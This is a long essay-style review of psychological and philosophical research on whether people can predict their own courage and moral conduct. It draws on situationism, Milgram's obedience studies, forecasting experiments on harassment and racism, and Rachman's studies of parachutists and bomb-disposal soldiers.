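Dunning and Helzer wanted researchers to measure this bias as well, partly because there are indirect hints that bias and correlation respond to different psychological processes. Helzer's earlier paper, *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, fits that suggestion. It found that people's predictions about themselves and their peers' predictions about them correlated equally well with later outcomes, but the peers were less over-optimistic. Dunning and Helzer also observed that accuracy about oneself may come from insight into human nature in general. The outsider on the train is an extreme case, because all she knows about each passenger is that he or she is a passenger. A passenger could use the same knowledge to correct most of her own optimism, by asking how often people in her position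 step in, without learning anything new about herself.

### How consistent is conduct?

To judge how well people predict their own conduct, we need to know how consistent that conduct is. If it varied at random from one danger to the next, no amount of self-knowledge could produce even a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show that people know themselves poorly.

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May compared how honestly the same schoolchildren behaved in different situations. The correlation between any two situations was only about 0.20. A child might be reliably honest with friends and still lie to parents or teachers. They concluded in 1928 that honesty was not a general trait and that such habits belong to particular situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes them as finding no correlation between situations,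 which overstates the result.

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) extended the doubts to personality in general. It started a long dispute between "situationists", who emphasise how much a person's behaviour varies with circumstances, and psychologists who think personality often explains behaviour.

Philosophers took up the dispute in the 1990s because it threatened a traditional idea of virtue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea holds that a character trait is robust (it shows across a wide range of relevant situations) and stable over time, and that someone with one virtue is likely to have others. The idea allows for occasional lapses, so a soldier who has fought bravely for years can fail in one battle and still be brave.

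Gilbert Harman thought that social psychology had undermined this picture so badly that there may be no such thing as character. He allowed that people have narrow dispositions, such as being afraid only of roller coasters or keeping quiet only in history classes, but he did not count these as character traits. He claimed that a person of seemingly ideal character does much the same thing in a given situation as anyone else would, apart from random variation.

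John Doris argued in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), and later in the book *Lack of Character*, that people's traits are mostly tied to particular kinds of situation. Such traits can last for years, and a person may have both good and bad ones. On this view, a woman could be dependably brave at sea and dependably timid with her manager, and it would be a mistake to ask which of these shows her real character. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Doris doesn't deny that some people have robust traits, but claims they are much rarer than people think. The reviewer also complains that Doris never satisfactorily explains what counts as one situation. This matters because how consistent someone looks depends on whether a fire at home and a fire at work count as the same test.

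Much of the situationists' evidence comes from experiments in which a small change of circumstances had a large effect. In one, Alice Isen and Paula Levin tested whether people leaving a public phone booth would help someone in need. Of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the booth, 14 helped, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. The formula from the train example gives a correlation of about 0.85 between finding a dime and helping. The study was very small and not every later attempt has reproduced the result, although Doris thinks it fits an established pattern.

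Even if finding a dime does make people more helpful, that doesn't show whether the people who helped would also have been more likely than others to help in a different situation. A stroke of luck could make everyone more helpful without changing their order from least to most helpful. The same limitation applies to Stanley Milgram's experiments, on which Harman relied most, in which most people obeyed an instruction to give what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. Results like these are good evidence that an outsider should start from the base rate for the situation, but showing that people have no lasting differences in character requires observing the same people repeatedly, as Hartshorne and May did.

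Situationists also try to explain why belief in character is so common if it is mistaken. Harman appeals to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Alfano agrees that most people lack robust traits such as courage, and has argued that our intuitions about traits don't give us knowledge that such traits exist. One of his arguments uses Robert Nozick's idea that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Alfano says we would call each other brave and honest even if nobody had robust traits, because of biases such as noticing what confirms our opinion of someone and forgetting what doesn't. The argument is relevant to Jones's acquaintances, who were sure about a man they had probably seen in only a few settings. But traits could still exist, and we could be right about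 them for bad reasons. People may also be roughly right about who is braver than whom and only exaggerate how much difference it makes.

Situationism has drawn many replies, which suggest, according to *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism*, that it has repelled more moral philosophers than it has attracted. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, gives reasons to doubt that the error found in laboratories is common in everyday judgements of people. Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the experimental data for the sake of argument, but objects in *Errors about errors* (2002) that the experimental situations did not adequately test a person's traits.

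Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*, replies that Harman has refuted only a naive idea of character, in which an honest person is equally honest in every situation. People have long described each other more carefully than that, for example as very brave about physical danger but less so about the risk of rejection. Some traits involve only a possibility, so a man can be "capable of great cruelty" without being likely to be cruel on any given day. Harman also accepts that people differ in their goals and in how they see a situation, and that this affects what they do. Kupperman argues that having better goals and noticing what matters may be a large part of good character, so Harman seems to concede much of what he denies.

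Drawing on Plato and Confucius, Kupperman raises the possibility that reliable virtue exists but is uncommon. Someone who behaves well in familiar surroundings may mainly want to fit in. Her neighbours will think her honest as long as honesty earns their approval, but she may be quite unreliable when it doesn't. Kupperman repeats a story from the anthropologist Richard Shweder that when Milgram's experiment came to Princeton, the one student who walked out at the start later exposed the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese villagers. That is a striking coincidence if character has no effect on behaviour, but the story is second-hand and concerns a single person, whom people remember because the two events match so well.

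More systematic evidence also links differences in honesty to conduct. People who score higher on personality questionnaires measuring a trait called Honesty-Humility tend to cheat less in experiments. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies to estimate the size of this link more precisely.

### The limit on predicting one act

Suppose that Hartshorne and May's 0.2 also holds for brave acts in different dangers. Following Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions, we can treat a person's bravery as the share of possible dangers in which she would act well. What she does in a particular danger depends partly on this share and partly on everything else, such as how she slept, who is watching and what kind of danger it is. If everything else varies independently from one danger to the next, two of her acts are related only because the same share lies behind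 both. The correlation between two acts is then the square of the correlation between the share and one act. So the correlation between the share and one act is

$$\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$$

Someone who knew exactly how brave each person was, and used only that knowledge, could predict people's behavior on a single occasion with a correlation of at most about 0.45.

On the train, where 30% of passengers intervene on average, a correlation of 0.2 between acts would mean that individual passengers' chances of intervening have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A fairly timid passenger might have a 10% chance and a fairly brave one a 50% chance. An observer who knew every passenger's exact chance would have an average squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for an outsider who gives everyone 30%. The correlation of 0.22 for the passengers' own answers is therefore better than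 it first appears, because it is about half of the possible maximum. The inconsistency of people's conduct does not explain the level error of 50 points, however, because anyone who knew the base rate could have avoided it.

Averages are much easier to predict than single acts. Kupperman refers to two papers by Seymour Epstein, from 1979 and 1980, which make the point that personality and behaviour correlate more highly when researchers combine many acts. The chance influences partly cancel out, while the person's own tendency remains. If two acts correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* acts, meaning its expected correlation with the average of another *k* acts by the same people, is

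$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With *r* = 0.2, the average of ten acts has a reliability of 2 divided by 2.8, or about 0.71. Four acts would give 0.5, and it would take 36 to reach 0.9. The true share would correlate with the average of ten acts at about 0.85, nearly twice as highly as with one. Averaging would not help if *r* were zero, but the low correlation that situationists cite against robust traits is compatible with large and lasting differences between people.

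In 2001 William Fleeson, a psychologist who defends the existence of traits, proposed thinking of a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states. Two people's talkativeness may vary equally over a day, yet they can have different averages that stay much the same from week to week. On his view, variation from one occasion to another is part of a trait and not an argument against its existence.

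This helps a biographer, who can look back over hundreds of acts, more than a commander who needs to know what a recruit will do tomorrow. Most people seldom or never face serious danger, so there won't be ten such acts to average.

It also means that a researcher should compare "I am brave" with many acts. If she compares it with only one, even someone who knows their own courage perfectly will seem to know it only moderately well. A single test is a fair check of "I would climb down", although it is a noisy measure of the speaker's judgement.

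The figure of 0.45 is a rough guide, since it comes from data on children's honesty from about a century ago. If brave acts in different dangers correlated at 0.1, the limit would be about 0.32, and at 0.4 it would be about 0.63. The limit also applies only to predictions from a general trait. A woman who knows that she stays calm in deep water but faints at the sight of blood can predict her behavior more accurately if she is told which of the two to expect. If Doris is right that people's narrower traits are stable, this is the most useful self-knowledge she could have. But she probably learned it by being in deep water and seeing blood, and someone who has never faced anything like the danger in question has no such experience to go on.

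## Do people stand up to authority and prejudice as they say they would?

People who refuse an experimenter's order or object to a racist remark seldom risk physical harm. They usually risk an awkward scene, or sometimes their job. Researchers can stage these situations in an ordinary office, so there is good data on this kind of courage. Most of the studies compare forecasters, who predict what they would do, with experiencers, who face the situation without knowing it is a test.

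### Obedience in Milgram's laboratory

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher". The "learner", an accountant trained for the part, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after pounding again at 315 he fell silent. A teacher who objected heard up to four set replies, the last being that he had no other choice and must go on. If he still refused, the session ended.

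Milgram described all this in detail to 14 Yale seniors studying psychology and asked them how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. The most pessimistic student expected three of the 100 to go to 450 volts, and the average estimate was 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) went that far, and none stopped before 300 volts. Psychiatrists also underestimated obedience. Milgram recalled in *The Perils of Obedience*, a later account for general readers, that they expected most people to go no further than 150 volts and only 4% to reach 300.

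Besides collecting those forecasts about strangers, Milgram asked psychiatrists, students and middle-class adults what they would do themselves. According to his 1974 book on the experiments, every one of them expected to stop before the end.

Milgram acknowledged that a written description might not convey what the situation was like, which would make the forecasts look worse than they were. But observers who knew the procedure thoroughly and watched through one-way mirrors also kept underestimating how far the men would go.

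The 65% figure does not show how much participants resisted. *Obedience to Authority*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, reports that nearly all of them tried to disobey. They drew the experimenter's attention to the learner's suffering, and many declared that they would not continue and then continued. Some got out of their chairs and sat down again. Recordings of the sessions complicate the picture further, as the title of PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) indicates. So someone who predicted "I would object" would probably have been right, but she would have been wrong to assume that she would then stop giving shocks.

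Another doubt is whether the men believed the shocks were real. When Milgram asked them afterwards how painful the last few had been, their average rating was 13.4 out of 14. According to Scientific American, obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief, which would be surprising if the obedient ones had obeyed because they knew the shocks were fake.

Ethics committees today would not allow anyone to repeat Milgram's whole procedure. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demanded to be let out in versions where the teacher could hear him. Four out of five of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the maximum of 450 volts. According to the textbook chapter, 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go on, compared with 82% of Milgram's, a difference that could easily be due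 to chance. Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, also found obedience close to the levels of the 1960s. These replications support the base rate up to 150 volts. The claim that as many people today would go on to 450 volts is a reasonable extrapolation.

### Forecasts by people who know the result

Milgram's forecasters could not have known the result. Many people have since heard of the experiment and could use its result to correct their expectations of themselves.

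Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, showed 564 Polish adults a six-minute video of the Milgram procedure that left out the outcome. They then asked participants for the last switch the average person would press and the last they would press themselves. The mean answers were 182 volts for the average person and 102 volts for themselves.

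Milgram's 40 men went to 405 volts on average, calculated from his table of where they stopped. The Poles' forecasts for themselves were therefore about 300 volts too low. The comparison is rough, because it sets Poles in the 2010s against American men half a century earlier. But it suggests that only 80 of those volts come from people thinking themselves better than average, and the other 220 or so from underestimating how far people in general would go.

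Of the 564 participants, 89 said they already knew of Milgram's work. They predicted that the average person would go to 203 volts, while the other participants predicted 161. Their predictions for themselves were also higher, at 111 volts compared with 94, but this difference was not statistically significant. Grzyb and Dolinski conclude that knowing about the experiment had essentially no effect on people's expectations of themselves. That conclusion is a little too strong, because with only 89 people in the group, the figures are compatible with a rise of up to about 39 volts, nearly as large as the rise for the average person. Still, people who knew about the experiment expected on average to stop at a point that all of Milgram's men had passed.

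Mazzocco and Reitler (2025), in *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, gave 414 online participants a first-person account of Milgram's experiment and told half of them that 65% of the original participants had obeyed to the end. Telling them the result avoided relying on who had already heard of Milgram, since those people may differ from others in education or interest in psychology. As usual, people predicted much less obedience than Milgram found, and less for themselves than for the average person. Being told the 65% figure made no significant difference to their predictions for themselves.

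Some of the optimism may come from how the study posed the question. In *Basic Instructions for Participants*, the study's published supplement, the reader's character grows uncomfortable and asks to stop several times. The text explains that a fourth refusal ends the session, which Milgram's men did not know. The form then asks participants to mark where they think they "would have stopped", so anyone who expected to go to the end had to mark the last switch as a stopping point. These features could lower everybody's forecast. They are less likely to explain why the 65% figure made no difference, since both halves of the sample read the same scenario and used the same scale.

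Someone who hears that 65% of people obeyed may have good reason to think herself less obedient than most, such as having walked out on an overbearing boss before. But hundreds of people can't all be exceptions, so unless Mazzocco and Reitler happened to recruit an unusually defiant sample, many of their participants had the most useful fact available about the situation and did not apply it to themselves.

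### An unethical request

Milgram's procedure led people on in small steps and gave them little time to think. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, designed a test without either feature. At VU University in Amsterdam, a stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described a study in Rome in which six people had spent time isolated, unable to see or hear anything. All had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked him to stop, but he had carried on so as not to spoil the data.

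The experimenter said he wanted to repeat the study with students, although some scientists thought that young brains were more sensitive to isolation. He needed the student to write a statement persuading the friends the student had just named to take part. The statement had to sound enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and not mention any ill effects. He hinted at similar paid work in future, then left the student alone for three minutes to think.

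He then took the student to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and a stack of forms from the university's research committee, and left for seven minutes. The student could write the statement or refuse, and could also report the study anonymously by putting a form in the mailbox.

A separate group of 138 students at the same university read a detailed description of this and said what they would do and what the average student there would do. The last column of the table shows what 149 students did when they went through it.

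| | Forecast for self | Forecast for the average student | Actual conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The level error for obeying is 73 percentage points, so at least 73 of every 100 forecasters would have been wrong about themselves. True compliance was slightly higher than the rate in the table, because nine of the 14 students who reported the study had written the statement first. Including them, 123 of the 149 students (83%) wrote it.

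The 18.8% in the middle column is the share of forecasters who correctly predicted that the average student would obey. It is not an estimate of how many students would obey, because each forecaster chose only one action for the average student. The other four fifths of forecasters were wrong about someone other than themselves.

Nothing obvious made refusing difficult. One "no" was enough, and the student made the decision alone, with no penalty for leaving. The people at risk were friends, not strangers. But the forecasters could hardly overlook the possibility of complaining, because they had read about the mailbox and the stack of complaint forms. A student sitting at the computer might have missed it. Bocchiaro and colleagues suspect that some of the 21 students who refused but didn't complain had not realized they could. This may explain part of the gap between predicted and actual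 reporting. It doesn't explain why so many students wrote the statement, because they could have refused without noticing the mailbox.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire on six personality traits, including Honesty-Humility, which other researchers have linked with less cheating. Those who obeyed, refused and reported did not differ significantly on any of the six. The three authors warn against making much of this, since only 35 students refused or reported, and they would have wanted a sample of more than 250. Still, the result does not suggest that future whistleblowers can be picked out by their descriptions of themselves, and nearly two thirds of people would say "yes" if an employer asked whether they would report wrongdoing.

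### Harassment and a racist remark

In the obedience studies, the experimenter asked participants to do something. Other researchers have tested whether people object when someone merely behaves badly towards them or in front of them.

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine being interviewed for a research assistant job by a 32-year-old man who asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether it is important for women to wear bras to work. The women were asked to write what they would do, not what they should do. Sixty-two per cent expected to ask him why he wanted to know or tell him the question was inappropriate, and 28% expected to walk out or confront him rudely. Sixty-eight per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the three questions.

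To see how women actually responded, Woodzicka and LaFrance advertised such a job and interviewed 50 women who applied, filming them with a hidden camera. They randomly chose which women would hear the harassing questions. The others heard questions that earlier raters had found equally surprising but not sexual, such as "Do people find you morbid?" None of the harassed women refused to answer a question, although some politely asked the interviewer why he wanted to know.

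The forecasters were also wrong about how they would feel. Twenty-seven per cent expected to be angry and only 2% expected to be afraid. But women who were asked the harassing questions reported significantly more fear than those who were asked the merely odd ones, according to Mind Hacks' *Why women don't report sexual harassment* (2017). They also gave more false smiles, which may have been meant to appease the interviewer.

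The applicants were older on average than the forecasters, and they wanted the job, while the forecasters only imagined wanting it. The harassed group was also small. Even so, chance and a few years' difference in age are unlikely to explain the difference between 68% and none.

The applicants weren't necessarily cowards, since an applicant might reasonably have decided that lecturing this man was not worth losing a chance at the job. Woodzicka and LaFrance were mainly concerned with how such forecasts affect other people. A juror who is sure that she would have confronted a harasser may take a woman's silence as a sign that the woman didn't mind. But a woman who says nothing may still have thought of objecting. The two researchers cite a laboratory study by Janet Swim and Lauri Hyers in which 45% of the women who considered confronting a sexist remark said nothing aloud.

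In *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*, Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009) tested how bystanders respond to racism, using 120 volunteers, none of them black. This account relies on Subrahmanyan's report in the Yale Daily News. Some volunteers sat in a waiting room with a white man and a black man, both actors. The black man left to fetch his phone, lightly bumping the white man's leg on the way. The white man then said nothing, made a racist complaint or used a racist slur, depending on the condition. Two other groups read about the incident or watched it on video and imagined being there. All the volunteers then said which man they would prefer as a partner for a task.

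Of the volunteers who read about the incident, 25% chose the white man as a partner, as did 17% of those who watched the video. They generally expected to be very angry, and many said they would confront him. Nobody in the waiting room confronted him, and most people there showed no significant sign of being upset. Accounts differ on how many of the people in the waiting room chose him as a partner. Subrahmanyan gives 71%, while York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think*, a release from the lead author's university, gives 63%.

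The discrepancy between 63% and 71% matters less than it seems. If the volunteers were divided equally, about 27 people heard a racist remark, so the difference is two people. Either figure is at least two and a half times what the forecasters predicted. With so few people, though, neither percentage is a precise estimate of how people in general would choose.

In a commentary on the study, Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie suggested a more forgiving explanation than hidden prejudice. People who imagined the scene thought of themselves as believers in equality, while those who sat through it may have thought of themselves mainly as cooperative research participants, there to do the task and ignore distractions. The same could be true of Milgram's men and the Dutch students. But workplaces and armies also give people roles to play, so the explanation doesn't make the forecasts any more reliable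 outside the laboratory.

### Cases where people act better than they predict, or just differently

People sometimes behave better than they predict. In an experiment by Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould, published in 2011 as *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, students took a maths test on which they had a chance to cheat. A comparable group read about the test and predicted how much they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than the forecasters expected to. They also showed more bodily signs of emotion, and the researchers concluded that the forecasters had not foreseen how strongly they would feel. A similar failure, known as the empathy gap, may also explain some cases in which people overestimate how well they will behave.

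Behaving well requires different things in the two kinds of case. A student who doesn't cheat only has to get on with the test, while Milgram's teachers had to break off something they had agreed to do, in front of the man who had asked them. If people underestimate how uneasy they will feel about doing something irregular, they will overestimate both how much they would cheat and how much they would defy authority. This is a guess from a handful of experiments, but it fits them better than the idea that people are simply vain.

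In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets compared imagined and real choices in a dilemma where the right choice is less clear. They showed participants a cage of five mice and a cage with one. They said the five mice would receive a painful but harmless electric shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that. Of the 192 who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button. In a separate group of 83 who only imagined it, 66% said they would.

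The forecasters here underestimated how often people would harm one animal to spare five. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right, so it is unclear whether the real participants were better or worse than the forecasters.

Unlike those in the other experiments, the participants in this one had also answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas beforehand, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Bostyn and his colleagues could therefore test for ordering accuracy, and they found that the answers did not predict who pressed the button. Such dilemmas may therefore be a poor test of how people behave.

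This experiment is weaker evidence about self-prediction. Saying you would push a stranger in front of a runaway tram to save five others is not a prediction of what you would do with mice. The people who did predict what they would do with the mice never faced the real choice. Also, 84% of those who faced it did the same thing, which leaves little variation for their answers to predict. Like the other experiments here, this one can only compare the share of people who predicted they would act with the share who did.

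### Do forecasters only say what sounds good?

An obvious objection to all the comparisons in which people forecast too much courage is that the forecasters may just have wanted to look good. If a researcher asks whether you would give a stranger a dangerous shock because somebody told you to, "no" is the only presentable answer, and it is easy to give. The forecasters may have privately suspected that they would obey. In that case, the 73-point gap in Amsterdam would be little evidence of how well people know themselves.

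Psychologists call this social desirability, and there is some reason to expect it here. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* describes several studies in which people rated themselves further above average on moral qualities such as honesty than on other good qualities such as competence. Woodzicka and LaFrance tried to prevent it by telling women to write what they would do, not what they should do, but such an instruction can't make people answer candidly.

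The forecasts about other people are better evidence against the objection. The Yale seniors had nothing to gain by predicting that only one stranger in a hundred would go to 450 volts, and psychiatrists had a professional reason to predict correctly, since they are expected to understand people. Four fifths of the Dutch forecasters were wrong about the average student. In the Polish figures, the error in predictions about people in general was nearly three times as large as the difference between those predictions and people's predictions about themselves.

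A defender of the objection could reply that people give a flattering answer about themselves and then assume that others are like them. Bocchiaro and colleagues think something like this happened in their study. But the reply works best if people believe their own answer, because someone who knows she is only trying to look good has no reason to expect strangers to act as she claims she would. Milgram's observers are even harder to explain this way, since they expressed disbelief while they watched other men press the switches.

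The cheating experiment also counts against the objection, because its forecasters said they would cheat more than people actually did. People who cared only about how their answers sounded would have predicted less cheating.

Posing probably explains little of the shared mistake about how people behave. It could explain more of the remaining gap between people's forecasts for themselves and for others, such as the 80 volts in Poland. A person who names a lower voltage for herself than for the average person may sincerely overrate herself, or she may know better and prefer not to say so. Her claim is inflated either way for an employer who relies on it, but in the second case she knows herself better than her answer suggests. Mazzocco and Reitler's conclusion that adults are "unable or unwilling" to apply Milgram's findings to themselves leaves both possibilities open. Researchers could try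 to distinguish them by paying forecasters for accuracy and later putting them through the test, which would give anyone who privately expected to obey a reason to admit it.

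## How well do people foresee their conduct in physical danger?

Milgram's men and the students in Amsterdam were never at risk of being hurt. Physical danger is harder to study because researchers cannot put people in mortal danger to check their predictions. But some people expect to face it. Gal (1995), in *Personality and Intelligence in the Military*, cites the historian John Keegan's claim that "How would I behave in a battle?" is the central question for any young man training to be a professional soldier. Most of the evidence comes from soldiers in dangerous jobs and from volunteers who agreed to face something they feared in a laboratory.

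### Expected fear and expected conduct

Stanley Rachman, a psychologist at the University of London, studied British soldiers who disposed of bombs or were learning to parachute. *Development of Courage in Military Personnel in Training and Performance in Combat* (Rachman, 1982) separates courage from fearlessness. It builds on the psychologist Peter Lang's idea that fear has three components: what people do, what they say they feel, and what happens in their bodies. These are only loosely connected, so a parachutist with a pounding heart can still jump.

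People can mispredict their fear and their conduct in different ways. The Amsterdam students who expected to refuse overestimated how bravely they would act. Someone who expects to be terrified on her first parachute jump but turns out to be only nervous has overestimated her fear. If she took the expected terror as a sign that she couldn't jump, she also underestimated herself. Rachman thought that many people underrate their ability to cope with danger, and he warned that judging them by how frightened they expect to be may underestimate their courage.

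He collected both kinds of prediction from 21 soldiers in the Parachute Regiment who had never parachuted. Over two weeks they had lessons, practised landing, and jumped from a balloon and then from an aircraft. Before the course, they expected their fear to reach 48 on a scale from 0 to 100. Afterwards, they rated their fear on the most dangerous jump at 40, a small but statistically significant difference. They predicted a performance score of 63 and later gave themselves 59.

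As a group, the trainees were therefore close to right about how well they would perform, but those who expected to do best were not noticeably the ones who later thought they had done best. With only 21 men, though, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.4, which is close to the rough limit of 0.45 for predicting a single act from a general trait. Also, only the jumper himself rated each jump.

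The trainees' ratings of their own skill were more informative. Before the course, each man said how capable he felt of jumps ranging from fairly safe to very dangerous. Those who felt more capable later reported less fear, with a correlation of −0.58. Because the group was so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.8. The men who had listed more fears of other kinds beforehand also reported more fear when jumping. So although the trainees overestimated their fear, they knew something in advance about how frightened they would be compared with each other.

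The trainees' fear was a poor guide to whether they would jump. All but one man, who injured his ankle, completed the course. A trainee who predicted "I will jump" would almost certainly have been right, but so would an outsider who made the same prediction about any of the trainees.

There are two reasons not to conclude much from the eight-point drop in fear. The men made their predictions before two weeks of training, so they may have judged correctly how frightened an untrained man would be. They also rated their fear from memory after the course, and Rachman found among bomb-disposal operators that such memories can be unreliable. One operator wrote in his weekly diary that he had been very frightened and jittery while dealing with a device, and later that a false alarm had made him very fearful. At the end of his tour of duty, during which he dealt with 23 explosive devices, he reported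 that he had not felt anxious before or during any task. His final report alone would make him seem fearless, when according to his diary he had courageously kept working despite his fear.

### What bomb-disposal operators said before they served

The operators belonged to the Royal Army Ordnance Corps and served tours of about four months in Northern Ireland. Between 1969 and September 1981 they dealt with more than 31,000 incidents, and 17 of them were killed. Rachman asked soldiers preparing for a tour how willing they were to carry out seven tasks, such as dealing with a car bomb in a town or a bomb in a petrol tanker. A score of 80 meant accepting a task without reluctance, and 60 meant accepting it with slight reluctance.

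Novices averaged 25 before a three-week training course and 74 after it. Their ratings of their own skill rose from about 28 to 80. These figures come from about 21 novices before the course and 13 after it, so the two groups were not exactly the same men, but the change is too large for that to explain much of it. Almost all the operators Rachman followed on tour then performed competently.

Anyone who had treated the novices' first answers as predictions would have expected far more refusals and failures. Those answers may have been accurate when given, since a soldier who does not know how to make a car bomb safe has good reason to be reluctant, but they were out of date three weeks later. An untested self-report can therefore mislead even if it was right at first, because the person changes before the test comes. Soldiers may also be able to do the job despite saying they are reluctant.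 In an earlier set of interviews, 44% of the soldiers who had already served a tour as operators still counted as reluctant before retraining.

Novices who had already served in Northern Ireland in another dangerous role, usually the infantry, were no more willing to deal with bombs than those with no military experience there. The groups contained only 8 and 13 men, but the result fits Doris's view that dispositions are often tied to particular kinds of situation. Hoaxes and false alarms did little for new operators' confidence, but making a first real device safe raised it close to that of experienced men. Novices were briefly overconfident; in the second week of the tour they were significantly more confident than the experienced operators, but by the middle of the tour they were less confident than them. Slightly over half of those who answered a questionnaire after the tour admitted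 at least one potentially dangerous mistake.

Army psychiatrists had also interviewed the men before selection. They recorded doubts about roughly 60% of a sample of 52 operators, yet virtually all 52 performed at least adequately. The psychiatrists were too pessimistic, perhaps because it is safer to doubt a man than to send an unsuitable one to defuse a bomb. This was the opposite of the error in the psychiatrists' predictions for Milgram, which overestimated defiance. The army psychiatrists would have predicted better by starting from the base rate, since nearly all trained operators succeeded.

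So few operators failed that the interviews and personality tests had hardly any failures to predict. Neither separated the weakest operators from the average ones. Rachman suggests that unsuitable men may have dropped out earlier, and that commanders may have given the weaker operators easier areas. Candidates also wanted to pass the personality tests, so many probably gave answers that made them look good.

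One test did distinguish the operators who later received decorations for gallantry. They had reported almost no physical or mental complaints, fewer even than their unusually healthy colleagues. Their general descriptions of themselves were therefore slightly informative, although they had said nothing about being brave. In a later laboratory experiment, decorated operators had lower heart rates than equally competent colleagues while making difficult judgements under threat of electric shock, but the two groups reported similar levels of anxiety.

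Rachman (1990), in *Second Year Report*, tried to use such measurements to predict courage by giving 28 operators a stress test before their tours. He classed the two men with low heart rates and low reported anxiety as probably courageous, and the four who were high on both as unlikely to be. Both men in the first group received excellent reports from their superiors. Of the other four, two performed below average, one failed the course just before his tour, and one was excellent. The results are encouraging, but they cover only six men and the analysis was preliminary. The men also reported the anxiety they felt during the test rather than predicting what they would do in Belfast.

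### Courage questionnaires and feared situations

Laboratory studies come closer to testing the claim "I am brave", because participants rate their courage and then face something that frightens them. In *The role of courage on behavioral approach in a fear-eliciting situation*, Norton and Weiss (2009) asked people who were afraid of spiders to complete a courage questionnaire and then approach a display of dead spiders. Those with higher courage scores tended to go closer, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person feared spiders.

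Adjusting for fear matters because someone may go closer only because she is less afraid. If two people are equally frightened and the one who calls herself courageous goes further, her answer is evidence about her persistence as well as her fear. But the study was small and nobody in it was in danger, so it would be a stretch to apply it to someone entering a burning house.

Melissa McKinlay and Peter Norton repeated the test with public speaking in *The role of courage in predicting behavior* (2022). Their 28 participants had all said at screening that they feared it. The experimenters also asked about spiders at screening to hide their purpose, according to Reynolds (2022) in *People who see themselves as more courageous do better in fear-inducing situations*. The courage questionnaire included statements such as "I tend to face my fears". Participants later had five minutes to prepare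 a speech and up to five more to give it, believing that judges were watching from another room.

Those who rated themselves more courageous spoke for longer, again after allowing for their fear. Their answers at screening, before they knew they would have to speak, predicted this as well as their answers just before speaking did. In earlier studies with the questionnaire, scores from the two occasions did not both predict behavior, so this result needs repeating.

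The study may also have missed the clearest failures of self-knowledge. The invitation revealed that the second stage involved public speaking, and many of those invited declined or did not reply. Some of them may have called themselves courageous at screening and then been too frightened to come.

Asking people how much they fear public speaking can also predict how long they will speak. In *Measuring Public Speaking Anxiety* (2021), a study of 95 university students, those who reported more anxiety beforehand tended to speak for less time. The courage questionnaire is useful only if it adds to what such a question predicts, as it apparently did among McKinlay and Norton's 28 participants.

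Few of these people were untested. Someone who is afraid of spiders has usually encountered some, and most students have had to speak in front of a class. When someone like this agrees that she tends to face her fears, she may be remembering that she stayed in the room last time. These studies are therefore better evidence that people can report how they usually handle a familiar fear than that they can predict how they would handle a new one.

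Facing physical risk in a laboratory does not necessarily show courage in the full sense, either. For the dissertation *An examination of courageous behavior in a laboratory setting*, psychology students took a series of tests, some involving physical risk. Students who did better on the physically risky tests tended to be keener on risk and excitement and more tolerant of physical distress. People with these traits generally felt no significant fear, so the tests may partly have picked out those who had little fear to overcome.

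### Picking out good fighters

Armies have often predicted who will fight well by asking people other than the soldier himself. In 1947 Stanley Williams and Harold Leavitt reported that US Marine officer candidates' opinions of each other predicted later combat performance better than several objective tests did. The candidates had seen each other tired and under pressure, which a written test cannot reproduce. But this result compares peers' opinions with tests, not with the candidates' predictions about themselves, so it does not show that a man's comrades knew better than he did. Studies of civilian life compare self-predictions with other people's predictions more directly.

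For the US Army's "Fighter" study of the Korean War, Robert Egbert and colleagues first identified good and poor fighters from accounts of their conduct in combat, then tested both groups to see how they differed. The results can suggest what kind of man fights well, but they cannot show that the two groups would have tested differently before combat. A good fighter who describes himself as confident, for example, may have become confident by fighting well.

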